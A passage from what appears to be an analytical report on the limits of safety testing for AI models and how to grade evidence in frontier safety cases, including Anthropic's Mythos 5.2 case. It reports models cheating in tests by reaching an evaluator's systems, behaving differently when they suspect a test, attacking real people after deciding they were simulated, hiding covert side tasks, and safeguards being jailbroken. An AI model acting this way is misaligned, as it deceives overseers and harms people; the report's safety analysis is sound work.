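Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
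| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A model that passes three million tests without a failure could still fail about a thousand times in a billion uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At that volume, the thousand failures could all happen within a day.

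The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Whether a thousand failures would matter also depends on the harm, since a company could tolerate a thousand rude replies but not a thousand usable plans for a weapon. If even one failure is too many, the developer would need about three failure-free tests for every use the product will have just to lower the bound to one expected failure.

A single failure in the three million tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million. A developer who finds a failure, fixes it and then counts the old tests as clean will overstate the product's safety, because the fixed model is a new version.

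### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft and power stations had the same problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability such software needs, because they would require an impractical amount of testing. For example, the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. To demonstrate this by the rule of three, engineers would need 300 million hours without a failure. That is about 34,000 years for one machine, or 34 years for a thousand machines running at once.

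Butler and Finelli also considered two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models predict future reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these also need too much testing. The other approach is to run several separately written programs, in the hope that they won't all fail together.

AI developers rely on something similar when they put filters around a model. If two filters each miss one dangerous request in 10,000, and they miss independently, both will miss only one in 100 million. But if 1% of the requests that get past the first filter also get past the second, both will miss one in a million. Butler and Finelli argued in a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments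 for it are too weak to justify it either. Independence is even less plausible for filters built from similar language models, since a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

Testing is still useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) calls the levels of reliability that scientists can justify "relatively modest". A few thousand test conversations without dangerous advice can support a claim that a hospital chatbot gives such advice less than once in a thousand conversations. A developer who claims that a catastrophe is much less likely than that needs other grounds, such as good evidence that the model can't do something the catastrophe requires.

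### What a new version does to the count

Strictly, the count of clean tests restarts at zero with each new version. That seems wasteful when the developer has good reason to think the new version is better. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues have studied this situation in conventional software. How much the old version's record counts depends on what assessors can justifiably believe about the change before they test the new version.

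The old bound applies in full to the new version if it is certain that the new version is no worse on any input. A small patch that removes one faulty step and changes nothing else might justify that certainty. Training changes a language model throughout, so nobody can be certain that it added no new ways to fail.

Now suppose the assessors are only 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one, and think there is a 10% chance that it fails once in 10,000 uses. That possibility adds an average of 10,000 failures per billion uses, ten times as many as the old bound allowed. Three trillion uses of the old version without a failure would not reduce this figure, because the assessors' doubt is about the effect of the change.

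If 30,000 tests of the new version produce no failures, the 10% chance of the feared flaw falls to about 0.6%, and the average number of failures falls from 10,000 to about 570. But if the flaw causes one failure in 100,000 uses, the same tests reduce the average only from 1,000 to about 780. A non-inferiority test with a few thousand cases would be even less likely to reveal such a flaw.

Using the assessors' belief about the old version as the starting belief about the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new version is better. Suppose the evidence on the old version leaves two equally likely failure rates, one in 10,000 uses and one in a million. The new version then passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessors start from the same two possibilities, the tests practically rule out the higher rate, and the estimate for the new version is one failure in a million uses.

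But perhaps the developer partly fixed the flaw, so that the higher rate is now one in 100,000. The new version is then better in one case and equally good in the other. A model with the higher rate has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so there is still a 29% chance that the new version has that rate. The correct estimate is 3.6 failures in a million. The improvement made the flaw harder to find, so the clean tests are weaker evidence of safety than the assessors assumed.

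Some simple programs may have no relevant faults at all, and a long record without failures can make this more credible. This reasoning doesn't apply to language models, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues found that many requests a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer.

Developers also argue from their experience with a family of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that the company's tests have missed) unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation the possibility that tendencies "might change suddenly with scale." If they can, good behavior in ten earlier models is weaker evidence about the next model than ten independent tests of it would be.

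### Whether the tests represent real use

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, but test failures often cluster. If three million tests consist of 3,000 questions in 1,000 wordings each, and the versions of each question tend to pass or fail together, the bound may be closer to one in 1,000 than one in a million. Some statistical methods don't assume independence, as the title of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) suggests, but near-duplicate tests still add little information.

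Attackers are a bigger problem because they search for failures. Someone who finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can reuse it and post it online. A failure that occurred once in a million ordinary conversations then occurs whenever people want it to. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, reported that AISI's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. For deliberate misuse, that time is a more useful measure than a failure rate on ordinary requests, though a few hours would hardly stop a determined attacker.

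Other failures occur under conditions that nobody planned to test. AISI once misconfigured a test of hacking ability, which made it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A correctly configured test might not have revealed this behavior.

A test also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and treats its counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches only one failure in ten, three million apparently clean tests support an upper bound of one in 100,000 on the failure rate, ten times higher than the rule of three gives. Detection may be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let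 monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. The figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

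Anthropic's own measure is narrower. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether its suspicion of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. According to company documents quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

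If 96% of the three million clean tests aroused suspicion and those tests count for nothing, only 120,000 remain, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. Discarding all the suspect tests is too harsh, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe it is, and it might behave the same way even if it does. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how large the correction should be. Developers could start to measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without the cues that suggest a test.

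A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied an incident in July 2026 in which Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people who had no part in the evaluation it was undergoing. In recreations of the incident, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

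Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight in that case, since it may not continue when the model no longer suspects a simulation.

### One try and many tries

Single-try scores can also make an inconsistent model look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% on a measure that forgives failed tries,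 so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably.

These figures don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The test measures mistakes, not dangerous behavior, but it shows why a safety test should repeat each question. If a model that is right 97% of the time fails at random, it has a 54% chance of getting through 20 tries without a mistake. But it may instead always fail on the same 3% of questions, which a developer can find and study. A single try at each question can't distinguish between the two. Even a perfect score on 544 representative questions would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in 180.

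### Forecasting rare failures from near-failures

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use repeated tries to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the harmful behavior. A query that gets 1,000 refusals in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. The highest probabilities, which mark near-failures, tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows.

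To make a forecast, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the score Q(n) that only one query in n exceeds roughly follows a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a larger n. If p is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In the invented example below, the exponent goes from −6 to −5, a factor of 5/6.

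| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 15,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 780 | Forecast |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

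However, the average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Such a forecast could reveal a problem before release, but a reassuring one would be weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions, but only in multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

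In the experiments, deployments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones. Developers can search for failures directly by optimizing prompts or retraining the model to misbehave, but Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can miss real failures and find others too rare to occur in use.

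The method suits frequent updates better than counting accident-free uses, because a developer can run the same queries on each new version and compare the near-failures. It works only if there are near-failures to measure. A model that behaved badly only after a particular trigger would have elicitation probabilities close to zero in tests without that trigger.

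## Grading the evidence in a frontier safety case

Testing alone can't rule out a rare catastrophe, so developers combine test results with other reasons to think a model is safe. A safety case sets out these results and reasons so that outsiders can check them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases for frontier AI are much newer, and people who write about them rarely state how good the evidence has to be.

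### From the top claim down

A safety case starts with a claim that is either true or false, such as "version 3 of the symptom chatbot is safe enough to advise adults in these six hospitals". The author divides this claim into subclaims, perhaps one about the chatbot's advice and one about what patients do with it. The author then gives evidence for each subclaim and uses arguments to connect the evidence to the claims.

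People often leave out the arguments that link the evidence to a subclaim. Suppose the chatbot gave no dangerous advice in 3,000 test conversations. That supports the subclaim only if the conversations resemble real ones and the graders would have noticed dangerous advice. The case also depends on assumptions, such as that staff keep children from using the chatbot. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any of these steps a defeater. If the developer trained the chatbot on the test conversations, the result is weak evidence. A good case lists its defeaters and explains how the author dealt with each.

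In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted their claims, arguments and evidence. Some claims are absolute, while others are only that a system is as safe as its predecessor or safe under stated conditions. A capability claim that a model cannot do something expires when the model improves. If controls are what prevent the model from doing it, the claim can also expire when the controls or the attackers change.

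Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families. The last column of the table adds what a new model usually does to each.

| Family | Examples | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests, red-teaming, user studies | Repeat |
| Comparative | Scores against people or other systems | Repeat, and check whether the baseline has changed |
| Model-based | Risk estimates from simulations or probability models | Recalculate with new inputs |
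| Expert-derived | Structured judgments, scenario analysis | Ask again if the judgment depended on the model |
| Formal methods | Mathematical proofs about software | Keep if the software and the proof's assumptions are unchanged |
| Operational | Logs, monitoring, incident reports | Keep as a record of the old version |
| Mechanistic | Explanations of a model's internal workings | Repeat, because training changes them |

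The studies had some common weaknesses. Authors often claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without showing that the baseline was safe. Many didn't state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most a tenth of the studies linked claims to monitoring after deployment.

Lee and colleagues propose reusable patterns for safety cases, including one for systems that keep changing. They want every safety case to name the events that require a new check, and they build on "dynamic" safety cases, in which software connects claims to live measurements. If a filter's miss rate rose above its limit, for example, the software could flag every claim that depends on the filter. This would help a hospital whose supplier updates the model without notice, but only if the measurement can detect the relevant change.

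### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think that researchers who write frontier safety cases use the term but follow little of the method used in other industries. There, engineers begin the safety case while they design a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Most frontier proposals address only the decision whether to deploy a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step. If a developer tests only the finished model, the most it can report is that it found no serious problem. Feakins and colleagues would also include earlier choices in the safety case, such as changing the training so that a model learns less about weapons.

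They also found a frontier template that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

The criticism is fair, but the comparison with engines is limited because engineers know what each part of an engine is for, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A safety case for a model therefore can't rely on careful training as much as one for an engine relies on careful design. Some developers also no longer limit their assessments to the deployment decision. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before staff use a model internally.

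### Which parts of GRADE transfer

A well-organized safety case can still rest on weak evidence, so it needs a grading method as well as a structure. GRADE is an obvious candidate. In the table below, "redefine" means the idea is useful but reviewers would have to look for something different, and "fails" means applying the rule would mislead them. GRADE users don't need the first two reasons for raising a rating when they assess trials, because trials already start at "high".

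| GRADE's reason | Benchmarks | Red-teaming | Uplift trials | Interpretability | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down: risk of bias | Redefine | Redefine | Unchanged | Redefine | Redefine |
| Down: inconsistency | Unchanged | Fails | Unchanged | Redefine | Fails |
| Down: imprecision | Unchanged | Fails | Unchanged | Redefine | Redefine |
| Down: publication bias | Redefine | Redefine | Unchanged | Redefine | Redefine |
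| Down: indirectness | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Up: large effect | Redefine | Fails | Not needed | Fails | Fails |
| Up: dose-response | Redefine | Redefine | Not needed | Unchanged | Redefine |
| Up: bias against the finding | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Fails | Redefine |

A benchmark is at risk of bias from leaked questions or poor prompting, which can make a dangerous model look harmless. Reviewers can check for such flaws systematically. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) appraised studies of software that chooses which AI model handles a request, and judged 38% of the comparisons to be at high risk of bias. For red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, reviewers would ask how skilled the testers were and how much time and access they had. For interpretability, the study of a model's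 internal workings, they would ask whether the method finds problems that researchers have planted.

The strength of incident evidence depends largely on how the company searched for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The scan missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

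If one red team can repeatedly defeat a filter, the filter can be beaten, even if nine other teams fail. The average result across the teams is therefore irrelevant, though a GRADE reviewer might lower the certainty of that average for inconsistency.

Standard confidence intervals suit benchmark scores, though only a quarter of the empirical papers in Mai and colleagues' collection reported how much results varied between training runs with different random starting points. The intervals don't suit red-teaming, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They can also mislead when incidents cluster. For example, all four incidents found in Anthropic's search came from one partner's misconfigured tests, so it would be wrong to infer a failure rate of four in 481 million.

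For interpretability, the main uncertainty is often what a reading means. As cheema describes, Anthropic estimated test awareness in Mythos 5.2 by scoring each transcript from 1 to 10 and counting those at 6 or above. More transcripts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the scores measure what Anthropic thinks they do.

Reviewers can look for missing trials in a registry, but companies usually publish no record of their internal test runs. A log of every planned run, including abandoned ones, would let reviewers check for missing results. Indirectness applies to all five kinds of evidence, though GRADE's four levels are too coarse to track frequent updates.

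A large effect can't strengthen a finding of no harm, because there is no effect to measure. The nearest equivalent is a large shortfall in a skill the harm requires. The dose-response criterion applies well to some interpretability experiments. If researchers amplify an internal signal in steps and the behavior increases with it, the signal probably helps cause the behavior.

In a safety case, the most useful reason for raising a rating is that any likely bias worked against the finding, although the Core GRADE papers drop this criterion. If a model fails at a step the harm requires, that failure is stronger evidence when the testers had no filters to get past and twice as much time as an attacker would have, because both advantages made success more likely.

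### What GRADE leaves out

GRADE has no category for an adversary. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug, but people who attack filters read published red-team results and change tactics, so publishing a detailed result can make it outdated. A grade for safeguard evidence should therefore state what kind of attacker it covers and how long the testers tried.

GRADE also assumes that the subject of a study isn't trying to influence the verdict. Researchers can often give the comparison group a placebo when patients' expectations might bias a drug trial, but they have no dependable equivalent for a model that recognizes a test. Reviewers could cap the grade for evidence of good behavior in tests until the developer has measured how much the model's behavior changes when it recognizes one.

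The third gap concerns evidence that the seller produces. GRADE users treat industry funding mainly as a warning sign of publication bias, but in frontier AI the developer often builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. Reviewers should at least record who chose each test, who ran it and who could edit or block the results.

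### A worked case for an invented model

Suppose a company wants to release Heron 2, a general-purpose model, with filters that block dangerous biology requests. The top claim in its safety case is that Heron 2, as sold, gives novices no substantial help with a biological weapon. The company defines substantial help as at least doubling the share of novices who succeed at the hardest laboratory steps, compared with using the internet alone.

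The safety case has two arguments, either of which would be enough. The first is that Heron 2 adds little even without filters, and the second is that the filters block most of the help it could give. The company assumes that nobody can run the model without its filters, and the second argument would fail if someone stole a copy.

Real developers use these kinds of evidence. For Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic listed expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests.

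| Evidence | Result | Reason for lowering | Grade for Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 500 laboratory problems, Heron 2 without filters | 30% correct, against 55% for experts | Two levels: written answers stand in for laboratory work, and a model worse than experts may still help novices | Low |
| Uplift trial of Heron 1, 400 people per group | 8% succeeded with AI, 7% without | One level for the harmless substitute task, one for the older model | Low |
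| Filter test, 3,000 dangerous requests in novices' words | Six got an answer (0.2%) | One level: the company wrote the requests | Moderate |
| Red-teaming by 12 outsiders, 80 hours each | No general way past the filters | One level: real attackers have more time | Moderate |
| Experts' list of the steps a novice would need help with | Dozens of dangerous answers needed | One level: judgment, never tested directly | Moderate |

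The trial is good, with about five times as many participants as Active Site's. Its uplift ratio is 1.14, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.86, so it rules out a doubling for Heron 1 on the substitute task. Its only weakness as evidence about Heron 2 is indirectness.

The argument needs the experts' list as well as the filter test. A novice who sent 200 dangerous requests would get past the filters 0.4 times on average, which is alarming if one answer is enough but much less so if the project needs dozens. The red-teaming addresses the separate concern that the novice could copy a method an expert had posted online.

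An argument that needs every item of its evidence can't be graded higher than the weakest item, so the filter route is moderate. The other route is low, and its two results don't raise each other's grade because neither shows what novices could do with Heron 2 in a laboratory. Since either route would be enough on its own, the whole case takes the higher grade, moderate.

Having two routes helps less than it seems to. Suppose the reviewers are 70% confident that the model adds little and 85% confident in the filters. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is 95.5%. But if the filters fail only when the model is also dangerous, that chance is only 85%, the same as with the filters alone. A more capable model makes both routes more likely to fail, so reviewers shouldn't assume independence.

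### Heron 3 arrives

Three months later the company releases Heron 3, which has a new underlying model and can read photographs but uses the same filters. The company has tagged each piece of evidence with the date, the test method, and the versions of the model, filters and tools that were tested. It can now mark each item for reuse if nothing the item depends on has changed, for recheck if a short test could show whether it still applies, or for revision if the reasoning no longer works.

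| Evidence | Mark | What the company finds | Grade for Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Recheck | 58% correct, now above the experts | Counts against the claim |
| Trial of Heron 1 | Revise | Two versions behind, and its participants couldn't send photographs | Very low |
| Filter test | Recheck | 9 of 3,000 written requests answered, but 60 of 1,000 requests with photographs | Moderate for text, none for photographs |
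| Red-teaming | Recheck | Not yet repeated | Low |
| List of steps | Reuse | The steps don't depend on the model | Moderate |

The safety case can't rely on the filter for photographs, because 6% of those requests get through. A novice who sent 200 would get about 12 answers. The company turns off photographs for biology questions, checks that users can't easily turn them back on, and narrows its claim to text.

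The company must also drop the argument that the model adds little, so the case depends entirely on the filters. Its grade falls to low until the outside testers repeat their work on Heron 3. If they again fail to get past the filters, the grade can return to moderate, but the case will be more fragile than before because only one argument supports it.

Real evidence needs the same tags. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. The model was still called Fable 5, so a filter test from June might no longer describe the product. In the summary of its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic stated that the new model had the same biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5. A version number for the safeguards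 would show whether this meant the ones from before or after the August change.

Anthropic already reuses evidence across models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so much of the existing case for the stronger model can also cover Opus 4.8. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covered Opus 4.1 but excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Stating which models a report covers at least prevents readers from applying its case to every later model with a similar name.

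### Grading schemes made for AI

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades released versions of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. It rates each of 40 capabilities, such as whether an agent's run always has a limit, from 0 to 3 for quality. Each capability also gets a separate evidence level, from documentation at the lowest to independent testing at the highest. Readers can therefore see whether a high rating for an emergency stop, for example, is based on the manual or on independent tests.

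The separation has precedents. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security, has seven assurance levels that describe how rigorously an evaluator checked a product, regardless of its security functions. The LEVI matrix for education tools similarly separates methods from outcomes.

Naik and colleagues then combine the two scores into a level from zero to seven stripes. An agent needs evidence from actual runs to get more than two. When they applied the scheme to the code and documentation of 30 public agents, 17 got one stripe and one got two. The level of the other 12 was undetermined because the language models acting as judges hadn't seen the necessary files.

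When the judges rated the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 outcomes stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when Naik and colleagues changed which evidence the judges saw. A company that chooses what to show reviewers could therefore influence its grade considerably, even if the reviewers are consistent.

Naik and colleagues revised their rules after seeing the first results and haven't yet validated the levels. The scheme measures engineering, so an agent with seven stripes could still be powerful enough to cause serious harm. For safety cases, the separate ratings are more useful than the stripes because a reader can see whether a low result reflects a weak safeguard or a strong one that nobody has tested.

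### Anthropic's case for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. They are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The safety argument is in two documents. The August Risk Report assesses the company's models as of July 15, and the new model's system card updates that assessment.

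One of the Risk Report's eight main claims about misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment the company hasn't detected is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it, but none is worded more strongly than "unlikely", and two are worded only as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can make a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But the arguments from earlier models and from the company's alignment tests would both look reassuring if models could hide bad behavior.

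Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, therefore supports much of the rest. The September card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Under the marking scheme above, this evidence would mark Claim 1 for rechecking, along with every claim that relies on it.

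Anthropic's ratings also combine the estimated risk with the certainty of that estimate, which GRADE keeps separate. In April, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from "low" to "very low". By September the rating was "low", which the company attributed to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader can't tell from the rating alone whether the estimated risk rose or Anthropic became less sure of it. Separate ratings for risk and certainty would show which had changed.

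Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon. It can therefore no longer argue that its best models are incapable of this, and the case for general release rests on safeguards. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic worsened its rating in this area after disclosing that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier. Tests of a classifier are weak evidence about a product if the classifier isn't working as intended in that product.

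To assess the risk of novel weapons, Anthropic ran exercises in which expert teams worked with Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No team's report on the bacteriophage task scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that exercise thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached Anthropic's threshold but asks what score would reach it. Unless Anthropic sets that score in advance, it could describe every increase as modest.

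The evidence on automated AI research is the most contested. By August, models scored too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests for the tests to distinguish between them. An unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, up from 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic still rated the risk low. By November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the company's threshold.

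Applying the rules from the Heron example gives roughly these grades:

| Anthropic's conclusion | Likely grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment risk is low | Low | Mostly in-house tests of models that often suspect a test |
| Safeguards keep the risk from known biological weapons low | Low | The classifier gap, and filters that change between and within versions |
| Mythos 5.2 can't replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons | Low | Small exercises and no stated pass mark |
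| Catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July | Moderate | Outside reviewers with extensive internal data agreed |
| Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold for automated research | Very low | Informed outsiders disagree, and the best tests have saturated |

A conclusion with a low grade may still be true. Anthropic also has private evidence, and someone who could see it might give some of these claims a higher grade.

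### What outside reviewers changed

Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but judged Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

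Anthropic responded with planned corrections, which METR covered in an updated review. METR (2026) also reviewed two versions of the company's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, the February 11 version and the revision Anthropic sent on March 3.

The terms of a review affect how much weight it deserves. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

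METR had much more access when it assessed automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

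METR (2026) drafted a summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card and approved it after Anthropic had the chance to edit it. METR observed an early snapshot on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. Its finding that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks should still hold if later training only made the model stronger. But a stronger model could invalidate METR's view that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

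### The objection that safety cases become paperwork

In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft that missed the danger. The Nimrod Review, the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that competent work on the safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

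Feakins and colleagues call this problem "paper safety" and fear that frontier developers could repeat it. They also discuss an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An author who must argue that a model is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should gather evidence about risks throughout development, which would answer much of Greenblatt's concern. But the Nimrod team worked in an industry that already had those methods, so knowing them is not enough to prevent paper safety.

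Anthropic's documents are substantive. The company raised its misalignment rating after bad news and revised reports when reviewers found mistakes. Its April report on Mythos Preview also lists observations that could change the company's assessment. However, the August report is 186 pages long, and one of its reviewers was Claude, which Anthropic trains and which is therefore not independent.

Timing is a more serious weakness. METR published its review of the automated-research section on November 5, sixteen weeks after the date the report covers. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and was four days from releasing Mythos 5.2. Reviewers could work faster if each system card listed every claim that had changed since the last full report, with its old and new grades. They would still need to reread the whole case from time to time, because a list of changes could miss a flaw in an unchanged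 claim, and the Nimrod's danger was in a part of the aircraft nobody had thought to question.

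## Provisional release and monitoring

Before a new model is released, reviewers have very little evidence about how ordinary users will fare with it. Provisional release is a way to gather more. The developer or regulator first lets a few people use the product under limits, then lets in more if the results are good.

A slow launch is not necessarily a test, though. Someone has to decide beforehand who gets access, under what limits, what to measure, and which results will widen or withdraw permission. For version 3 of the imaginary symptom chatbot, the hospitals might decide on this:

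| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | 600 patients at one hospital | 3,750 patients at six hospitals | All adult patients |
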